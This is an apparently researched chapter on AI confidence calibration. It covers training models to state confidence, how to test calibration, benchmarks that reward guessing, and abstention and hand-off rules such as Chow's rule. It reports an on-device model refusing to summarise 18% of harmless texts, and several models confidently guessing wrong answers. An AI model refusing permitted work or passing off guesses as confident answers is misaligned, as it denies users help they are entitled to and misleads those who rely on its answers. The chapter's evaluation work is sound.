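A user who plans to abstain below a certain confidence could tell the model the threshold and let it decide when to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this in January 2026 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. During training on mathematics problems, each prompt included a randomly chosen threshold t and the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model with calibrated confidence should answer when its confidence is above t and otherwise say "I don't know".

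It didn't work. The model learned to refuse more often, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It refused questions even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave some wrong answers at a threshold of 1. Wu and colleagues think the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

They then had the model state a confidence and applied the thresholds afterwards. The reward for an answer was the average of what the model would have earned at every possible threshold. With all thresholds weighted equally and the points rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, this average is 2cq − q², which is another form of the MIT reward. The model no longer has to learn a different behaviour for each threshold, because the same honest confidence estimate can be used with all of them.

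This version worked. The table compares it with larger models from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. BeyondAIME has 100 very hard mathematics problems, and SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, on which the small model had no extra training. The calibration error is smoothed, so it doesn't depend on how the evaluator groups the answers.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
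|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 63 points | 0.72 | 6.2% | 82 points | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 18 points | 0.90 | 5.8% | 46 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 43 points | 0.70 | 54.5% | 45 points | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 16 points | 0.71 | 43.8% | 10 points | 0.84 |

On the mathematics problems, GPT-5 was right far more often than the small model, but the small model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.208, only slightly better than the 0.218 it would have scored by giving its average accuracy, 68%, as its confidence on every problem. The small model scored 0.161, compared with the 0.239 it would have scored by giving its own average accuracy every time. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the small model had been trained on this exact task and GPT-5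 was only prompted.

The SimpleQA results are weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest. Their paper describes the small model's calibration as on a par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The small model's calibration error was 46 points, which matched Gemini's, but Grok-4's was 31 and GPT-5's was 10. Because the small model answered only about one question in 17 correctly, an error that large means it was still badly overconfident. A developer could have removed nearly all of the error by attaching "6%" to every answer. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence that something carried over from mathematics to factual questions, because no correction applied afterwards could have produced it.

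Wu and colleagues also took confidence estimates from the critic, a second network that their training method already uses to predict how much reward the model will get. The calibration error of these estimates was 6 points on BeyondAIME, the lowest for any model they tested there, but 67 points on SimpleQA. The critic had apparently learned how often the model succeeds at mathematics problems, which does little to predict its performance on other tasks.

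### What a model learns when it learns its own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied why trained confidence works better in some cases than in others. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions came from a general science exam, a medical exam and a set of arithmetic problems. The training and test questions covered separate topics.

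Each model's answers were scored for accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly across the options. A model that firmly prefers a wrong option therefore has an accuracy near 0 and a consistency near 1.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe that read the models' internal state reached a correlation of 0.73. Part of that gain may come from using a probe instead of stated numbers.

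For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, trained confidence on arithmetic had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On the medical exam, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted that it would probably be right on many medical questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

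Yax and colleagues suspected that the subject mattered less than how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic topics were all similar, whereas a medical test topic such as ophthalmology could be unlike anything in training. To check, they tested every model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic problems but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

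The models seem to learn two separate skills. The first is detecting how settled their own answer is, which is possible for any question. This skill appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. The second is predicting their accuracy from how well they have done on particular kinds of question. It appeared later and worked only on questions similar to the training data.

This may explain why the estimators of Kapoor and colleagues worked well on subjects that were almost absent from their training data. Consistency is a fairly good guide to accuracy when a model mostly knows the subject, so an estimator can rely on it and still do well on average. Such an estimator fails on the model's firmly held errors. Yax and colleagues think these may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one.

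The experiments covered only small, compressed models answering multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models that reason before answering might catch more of their own mistakes. Until someone shows that they do, a hospital that wants a model's confidence to reflect its accuracy on drug interactions should include graded questions on that topic in the training, and should not expect the result to hold for classes of drugs those questions left out.

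## Testing whether stated confidence can be trusted

A model that is well calibrated on its developer's questions may not be well calibrated on a hospital's cases, so the hospital has to test it on those cases. The evaluator collects cases like those the model will handle in use and records the model's confidence in each answer before anyone knows whether the answer is right. The evaluator then groups the answers by confidence and compares the confidence in each group with the fraction correct. The arithmetic is easy, but getting enough cases and grading them correctly is hard.

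### Collecting the answers

The evaluator should draw cases at random from recent work, because exam-style questions can be tidier than what people type. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reworded test tasks with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users while keeping the meaning the same. On one of their two benchmarks, several models became much less accurate.

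The system tested should also be the one people will use, with the same prompt, tools and settings. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model that Apple builds into its devices. They chose the general version that outside developers can put in their apps, because Apple's own published results cover a specialised version that those developers can't use.

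The model then answers every case and gives its confidence, and the evaluator stores both before grading. Rabanser and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task, while it could see the record of its work. If the reply contained no usable number, they substituted an estimate based on how many errors the model had run into. An evaluator who uses a similar substitute should count how often it happens, because those cases test the substitute rather than the model's own rating. The evaluator should also record abstentions, because otherwise a system could improve its results by not answering hard cases.

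Whoever grades the answers shouldn't see the model's stated confidence, because it might influence the grade on a borderline answer. If the hospital has already used some graded cases to correct the model's confidence, it needs different cases for the test.

### A table of 500 answers

Suppose a hospital tests an imaginary model on 500 questions about drug interactions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct if calibrated | Correct in the test | Fraction correct | Gap |
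|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 297 | 294 | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| All | 500 | 449 | 432 | 86.4% | |

The calibration error, weighted by group size, is

(300 × 1 + 100 × 10 + 60 × 10 + 40 × 5) / 500 = 4.2 points

Chance accounts for part of this. A perfectly calibrated model with the same four groups would show an average error of about 1.8 points, because the observed fractions vary randomly around the stated confidence. The clearest fault is at 90%, where the model made 20 errors instead of the expected ten. A calibrated model would make that many errors only about once in 500 tests. The gaps at 70% and 50% could be due to chance.

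To measure discrimination, the evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 432 × 68 = 29,376 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 22,236 of them, and the two are tied in 4,624. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 24,548/29,376, or 0.84. Ties matter because models tend to state the same few confidence values. Giving ties no credit would lower the result to 0.76.

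The Brier score is 0.096. If the model had stated its average accuracy of 86.4% every time, the score would have been worse, at 0.118, so its stated confidence helps show which answers to trust.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

Many evaluators use ten groups of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). In the example, this puts the answers at 99% and 90% in one group of 400, where average confidence is 96.75% and accuracy is 93.5%. The calibration error is still 4.2 points, but the table no longer shows that answers at 90% are right only 80% of the time, which is what a hospital with a threshold of 85% most needs to know.

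Merging groups can also make the measured error smaller. If the evaluator combines the answers at 70% and 50%, the model's overconfidence in one group partly cancels its underconfidence in the other, and the total error falls to 3.4 points. In an extreme case, a model might be right 70% of the time both when it states 50% and when it states 90%. If there were equal numbers of each, merging them into a single group would give an average confidence of 70%, a fraction correct of 70% and a measured error of zero.

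Sorting answers into narrower confidence groups can exaggerate calibration error because each group contains fewer answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers, all with confidence close to 80%. Chance alone will produce a calibration error of about 4.5 percentage points with ten groups of 50, and nearly 10 points with 50 groups of ten. A calibration error therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the groups and their sizes. Comparisons between two models should use the same groups, fixed in advance. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is calculated from each answer separately.

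### Too few errors at the top of the scale

High-stakes users care most about the answers with the highest confidence, which are the hardest to check because errors are rare. Among 300 answers at 99% confidence, about three will be wrong if the model is calibrated, and about six if its true error rate is twice as high. A sample of 300 is too small to distinguish these rates reliably. A model with a 1% error rate would make six or more errors in about 8% of such tests, and a model with a 2% rate would make three or fewer in about 15% of them. If a model made six errors, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from 0.7% to 4.3%.

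Whether this uncertainty matters depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer gains one point and an error loses 19, the hospital should use the answers whether the error rate is 1% or 2%. If an error loses 99 points, the hospital breaks even at 1% and loses an average of one point per answer at 2%.

To tell the two rates apart, the hospital would need about 1,700 answers at 99% confidence. The expected numbers of errors would then be 17 and 34, and a cut-off of 25 would classify either model correctly about 95% of the time. (Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 300 answers, by the 3/n limit, would require all 300 to be right.)

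The model gave 99% confidence to three-fifths of its answers, so the hospital would have to run about 2,800 cases to collect 1,700 at that level. Because the evaluator records confidence before grading begins, a pharmacist has to grade every answer at 99% but only a random sample of the others.

### Checking subgroups separately

Suppose 250 of the 300 answers given at 99% confidence concerned adults and 50 concerned children, and the model made one error on the adults and five on the children. It was then right 99.6% of the time for adults and 90% for children. If the true error rate for children were 1%, five or more errors in 50 answers would occur about once in 7,000 tests. So the five errors on children are strong evidence of overconfidence, even though the six errors in the whole group aren't.

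An evaluator who checks enough subgroups will find some that look bad by chance. Among 20 subgroups of 50 answers, each with a true error rate of 1%, nearly two on average will contain at least two errors and so appear to have an error rate of 4% or more. It helps to name the important subgroups before the test and to retest any surprising one on new cases.

The evaluator must also define subgroups using only information available before the model answers. If "hard cases" means the cases that models tend to get wrong, even a calibrated model will look overconfident on them. GAIA, a benchmark of web-browsing and file-handling tasks, sorts them into three levels by the steps and tools they require. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination were modestly worse at the harder levels, though this varied a lot between models. A hospital that sends a model only its difficult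 cases should therefore not rely on a test made up mostly of routine ones.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in an answer key make a model look overconfident when it confidently gives the right answer, and they distort the measured error rate most at high confidence, where real errors are few. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and 2% of the key's entries are wrong. Of 300 answers at 99% confidence, about three will be real errors, and the key will mark about six right answers as wrong. The measured error rate is then 3%, three times the 1% that the model's confidence implies. At 50% confidence, the same key lowers the fraction marked correct only from 50% to about 49%.

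In τ-bench, a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline and other businesses. After other researchers found flaws in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the remaining 26. Accuracy rose without the flawed tasks, and calibration improved more than any of their other reliability measures.

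A second expert should check every high-confidence answer that the answer key marks wrong, and a sample of those it marks right. Checking only the answers marked wrong could only raise the model's score. Automated graders can mark correct answers wrong, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders also sometimes pass long answers that are wrong, which makes an overconfident model look better than it is.

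### Why accuracy benchmarks reward guessing

Most published tests don't measure confidence. They count only right answers, which favours guessing just as the usual training reward does. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that can reliably answer 60 and guesses the rest will score about 70. An equally capable model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 will score 60. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, which further encourages guessing.

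In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench's graders score replies to real users' requests out of ten. They are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. "I don't know" might therefore score lower than a reply that looks helpful but contains a made-up fact. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, publishes a calibration error for each model, but its main score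 is accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues argue that more tests for hallucination would not solve this, because the popular leaderboards would outweigh them. They propose changing the existing tests so that each question includes the scores for a wrong answer and an abstention, which they call an open rubric. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75. The best strategy is then to answer only when confidence is above 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives an equivalent rule, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error.

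### An experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have successors. They wanted to know whether a test's scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and otherwise abstains.

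The first round used ordinary questions that didn't mention scoring. The table gives the share of questions that each model got right, got wrong or declined to answer. The last two shares are calculated from the published scores, and rounding may put them off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer, without the check | Right / wrong / no answer, with the check |
|---|---|---|
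| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut errors by about two-thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, because some of the answers it withheld were right. With the check, Grok 4 made less than a third as many errors, but its score on an accuracy leaderboard would fall 13 points.

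In the second round, each question included its scoring rule. The next table gives the average score per question, without and then with the check. When errors carry no penalty, the score equals the accuracy.

| Model | Errors cost 0, rule not stated | Errors cost 0, rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
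| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question included the rule, the check improved every model's score, so a developer would have a reason to adopt it. When errors carried no penalty, the rule was never to abstain, so the check worked slightly differently and the model picked the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column therefore come from choosing between answers, not from withholding any. When each error lost a point, the check helped whether or not the question included the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to make it worthwhile.

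Stating the rule also helped by changing how the models behaved, even without the check. When each error lost a point, stating the rule alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Asking Claude for its best guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding a fair number of right answers. A test that doesn't state its scoring can't distinguish a less knowledgeable model from a more cautious one. Guessing also explains o4-mini's lead in accuracy over GPT-5-mini on ordinary questions. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was ahead by 21.8% to 20.2%.

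Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the question included the penalty for an error. The test can therefore reveal overconfidence without asking a model to state its confidence as a number. A hospital could run the same test at its own threshold.

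The experiment used one set of short questions and ran the four models on default settings, so it isn't a fair ranking of them. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model that declines to answer when a test describes the penalty may still guess when a pharmacist asks about a drug without mentioning one.

### Calibration and discrimination in AI agents

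Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, all released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every one of GAIA's 165 tasks and τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks five times.

Calibration, or how well a model estimates how often it succeeds, improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, or how well a model predicts which tasks it will fail, did not improve consistently. It was generally better in newer models on τ-bench, but it stagnated on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones.

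The detailed results for τ-bench are less encouraging than the summary. Every model was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models were somewhat better calibrated. Dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it helped modestly. The models were better calibrated on GAIA, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident there.

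Twenty-six tasks are too few to measure discrimination well. Attempting each task five times gives 130 results, but they still cover only 26 different tasks. If a model succeeds on 20 tasks and fails on six, confidence scores unrelated to success will produce an AUROC between about 0.23 and 0.77 in 95% of tests. The GAIA results deserve more weight because they are based on more tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues used only the models' own confidence ratings, arguing that ordinary customers of frontier models have no other practical source of confidence. That is too pessimistic, since anyone can ask a question several times and compare the answers. Their results don't show how well a customer could do with that method.

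### An audit of a model on people's phones and laptops

Pandey and colleagues compared Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, with three open models of similar size. Their main test used 2,900 factual questions. They also asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. They counted an answer as confident if the model rated its confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

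| Model | AUROC | Calibration error | Factual questions answered confidently and wrongly | False premises answered confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device | 0.47 | 70 points | 68% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 65 points | 66% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 54 points | 36% | 13% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.50 | 57 points | 54% | 7% |

The Apple model's average confidence was 98.8 out of 100 and hardly varied, so its calibration error is little more than the difference between 98.8% and its accuracy, which must have been about 29%. Pandey and colleagues therefore treat the AUROC as the more meaningful result. The stated confidence of all four models was useless for deciding which answers to trust, and correcting the numbers afterwards wouldn't help.

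The same model also refused to summarise 18% of a set of harmless texts, while the other three refused none. It answered one kind of request too often and refused another too often. An overall abstention rate would average these two faults and might look reasonable.

Careful reading can't make up for the missing signal. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging words and readability. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model the same question five times and abstaining when the answers disagreed worked much better. On 103 factual questions, this reduced confident errors from 57% of questions to 5% and raised accuracy on the questions answered from 43% to 83%. But the model answered only 29 of the 103 questions and got 24 right, so the 95% confidence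 interval for that accuracy runs from about 64% to 94%.

The grader accepted only answers that matched the key after minor tidying, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded differently. That would exaggerate the overconfidence of all four models, though it is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. The open models ran on remote servers rather than on a device, which makes comparisons with the Apple model less certain. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which build of Apple's software they tested, so the results may not describe the model on a phone that has since been updated.

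### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, from a company that compares AI models. Its accuracy figure counts right answers, and its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", calculated as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

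The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to get right. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, had the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 12/21, or 57%.

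It would be a mistake to conclude that 57% of Fable's answers are false. Two imaginary models, each given 1,000 questions, make the difference clear:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Model Q | 200 | 32 | 768 | 4% | 14% |

P and Q are about equally trustworthy to someone who relies on their answers, but P answers four times as many questions. A model that knows almost nothing can have a very low rate if it nearly always abstains. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

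The rate isn't a measure of calibration either, because models aren't asked to state their confidence on the test. To get the best net score, a perfectly calibrated model would answer whenever its confidence was above 50%, and some of those answers would be wrong. But if a hospital already plans to ask a model questions it may not be able to answer, a high rate is a useful warning that the model will often make something up.

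Memorised questions don't seem to distort the scores much. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier scores aren't comparable with later ones.

### Whether capable models will become calibrated anyway

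Some AI researchers expect overconfidence to disappear as models improve, without any special training. A model that is always right is calibrated if it states 100% confidence every time. These researchers argue that overconfidence would disappear well before models reach that point, because general overconfidence is easy to detect and correct. If a capable system's 90% answers were right only 70% of the time, it would detect the gap and lower its stated confidence.

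Rabanser and colleagues accept the point about perfect accuracy but think it has little practical value, because today's models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep writing harder tests. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in how easily users can work around their failures. If a model always fails on the same recognisable tasks, users can route those tasks elsewhere, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

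The argument about noticing mistakes depends on feedback. A model can learn its error rate on code that either passes a test or doesn't, but it may rarely get feedback on the outcomes of its medical advice, and many deployed models don't learn from individual mistakes at all. A model could become calibrated where grading is easy and stay overconfident where it is slow or expensive, which includes many high-stakes uses. The optimists can reply that a capable model learns general lessons from a few examples. The experiments by Yax and colleagues on small models count against that reply, since trained confidence followed accuracy only on questions similar to the training data, but larger models may generalise better.

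A fix that is easy for developers to make is also not one they will necessarily make, particularly while leaderboards reward guessing.

The improvement in calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found doesn't settle the dispute. As in the MIT experiments, an overconfident model's calibration error can fall simply because its accuracy rises. If a model states 99% confidence in every answer and its accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, its calibration error falls from 39 points to 4, but it is still wrong five times as often as its stated confidence implies. Developers may also have trained recent models to be calibrated, as Rabanser and colleagues suspect, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it.

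Discrimination is better evidence because it doesn't automatically improve with accuracy, and on GAIA it hasn't kept pace. The optimists' strongest point also doesn't apply to it, since a model that uniformly lowers its stated confidence still ranks its answers in the same order. It seems reasonable to expect models to become less overconfident overall as they improve, but much less safe to expect them to learn which of their answers are wrong.

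Differences between companies suggest that willingness to abstain depends heavily on training. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model but guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, while Gemini 4 Carbon guesses on 4% of such questions. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, an earlier Gemini almost never abstained, while an earlier Claude abstained on a third of the questions. If capability determined this behaviour, the two companies' models probably wouldn't have swapped places within a year.

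A more direct test would be to train models of several sizes by the same method, with no reward for calibration, and give each size questions hard enough to hold its accuracy at a fixed level, such as 70%. If the larger models still had a higher AUROC, greater capability would be improving discrimination on its own. A hospital can test each new version without waiting for that result, by keeping its 500 graded cases private and running them again.

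## Deciding when to answer, abstain or hand over

After testing a model's confidence, a hospital still has to decide what the system should do with each answer. That decision depends partly on what happens to the cases the system doesn't answer. Someone has to handle those cases, and the earlier examples mostly left out that work.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it with a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for rejecting a case. The system should give its most probable answer if the probability that the answer is right is above 1 − c, and otherwise reject the case.

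The threshold rule used earlier is Chow's rule in different units. Chow's rule is to answer when confidence is at least 1 − c, where c is the loss from handing over as a fraction of the loss from a wrong answer, both measured relative to a right answer. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 19. Suppose that handing a case to a reviewer now loses 0.5 points. A wrong answer is 20 points worse than a right one and handing over is 1.5 points worse, so c is 1.5/20, or 0.075, and the threshold falls from 95% to 92.5%. Model B, which is calibrated, still answers the 700 cases where it states 98% confidence and hands over the 300 where it states 38%.

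Answering and handing over score the same at 92.5% confidence. If the system answers 40 cases at that confidence, it gets 37 right and three wrong, for a score of 37 − 57 = −20. Handing over all 40 also scores −20.

Model B still answers 700 cases and hands over 300, because none of its confidence values lie between 92.5% and 95%. The handovers reduce its net score by 150 points, from 420 to 270. A model with many answers at 94% would withhold them if abstaining had no penalty, but would give them if each review deducted 0.5 points, because each answer loses only 0.2 points on average.

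Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so it doesn't require calibration at every level. With a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%. A hospital with one fixed threshold can therefore tolerate some miscalibration far from it, but that miscalibration may start to matter if the hospital's costs change and the threshold moves.

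### The error-coverage curve

A hospital that isn't sure of its costs can look at every threshold at once. It ranks the test answers from most to least confident and works down the list, plotting the error rate among the answers included so far against coverage. The 500 drug-interaction answers tested earlier give four points on this curve:

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases | Error rate of the group just added |
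|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 6.5% | 20% |
| 70% | 92% | 10.9% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 13.6% | 45% |

Withholding the 40 least confident answers for review removes 18 errors, or almost one for every two cases reviewed. Removing one error takes five reviews at 90% confidence and 50 at 99%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in Chow's analysis, where rejecting cases helps less as the error rate falls.

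The curve also shows discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Model A gives every answer 80% confidence, so its curve is flat, because withholding answers at random leaves the expected error rate at 20%. Model B's error rate is also 20% at full coverage, but it falls to 2% at 70% coverage.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that, for any required coverage, the best way to choose which cases to answer is to set a threshold on the probability of error. If many cases tie at the threshold, the system answers a random fraction of them. To reach 70% coverage in the table above, it would answer all 300 cases at 99% and half of those at 90%, for an error rate of about 4.6%. The proof uses the true probability of error, so a model whose confidence ranks cases badly will have a worse trade-off between coverage and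 error rate.

A model can also have a low error rate on the cases it answers because it abstains too often. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *I-CALM* by asking models for a best guess whenever they abstained, which showed how many correct answers the models had withheld. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts.

| How the system decided whether to answer | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases | Share of errors withheld | Share of right answers given |
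|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |

The model had the lowest error rate when it was allowed to say "I don't know", but it then withheld more than half of its right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If each error loses one point, using the confidence threshold scores about 20 points per 100 questions and allowing the model to abstain scores 16. If each error loses three points, the scores are −16 and 3.

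The I-CALM prompt includes a request for the model's confidence, principles such as honesty and humility, and a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under that rule, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident, but 36% of its answers were wrong, so it answered too often. Averaged over three models, I-CALM separated errors from right answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative with the same coverage, but for GPT-5 mini a simple threshold on stated confidence worked slightly better.

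### Reviewers who make mistakes

Model B's score of 270 counts a handed-over case purely as a cost, with no credit for what the reviewer does with it. Suppose the reviewer answers the case, is right with probability r, and earns or loses the same points as the system. Handing over is then worth

(1 + L)r − L − c

where L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. With L at 19 and c at 0.5, the value of Model B's 300 handovers depends heavily on the reviewer:

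| Reviewer's accuracy on these cases | Points per handover | Total score with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 570 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 420 |
| 96% | −0.3 | 330 |
| 90% | −1.5 | −30 |

If leaving a question unanswered causes the hospital no loss, handing it over is not worthwhile when the reviewer's accuracy is below 97.5%. If someone has to answer, the alternative is the system's own answer, so handing over is worthwhile only when the system's confidence is below r − c/(1 + L), which is 93.5% for a reviewer who is right 96% of the time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the general principle that consulting an expert is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the expert's fee.

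Sending every case to a person isn't always the cautious choice. Model B's 700 answers at 98% confidence earn an average of 0.6 points each, or 420 in total. Giving those cases to the reviewer who is right 96% of the time would lose 210 points instead.

The hospital should measure the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the system hands over, because these may be hard for people too. A pharmacist who is right on 99% of routine questions could be right on only 90% of those the system hands over. New evidence, such as a blood test, may help more than a second opinion based on the same facts. Dixon recommends using a model's estimate only within the range of cases used to validate it, and otherwise abstaining, seeking more evidence or asking a person.

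### Reviewers who run out of time

Suppose the reviewer is always right but has time for only 200 of Model B's 300 handovers. If the system answers the other 100 itself, at 38% confidence, it loses an average of 11.4 points on each. The total score is then −620, compared with 520 if the system can leave those 100 unanswered without penalty. A hospital therefore has to decide in advance what the system does when the queue is full, because answering anyway could do more harm than all the reviews prevent.

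Even before the queue is full, each case sent for review delays the ones behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy when cases arrive one at a time and waiting is penalized. Under this policy, the system should hand over a case only if the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of the review plus the extra waiting it will cause.

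In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. If reviewers could deal with every case immediately, the system would hand over anything below 75% confidence. But they have only a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round, so the threshold is never above about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. When pharmacists have a backlog, a dose checker built this way would let through some answers that it would otherwise send to them. This makes the best use of reviewers' limited time, but the error rate rises with the workload.

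The system in these experiments had to learn how reliable each confidence level was while it was running, and it received feedback on an answer only if a reviewer checked it. If a few lucky cases make a confidence level look more reliable than it is, the system stops sending answers at that level for review and may never correct the error. The method of Saketos and colleagues avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. A simpler precaution is to keep reviewing a small random sample of the answers that the system would have given on its own.

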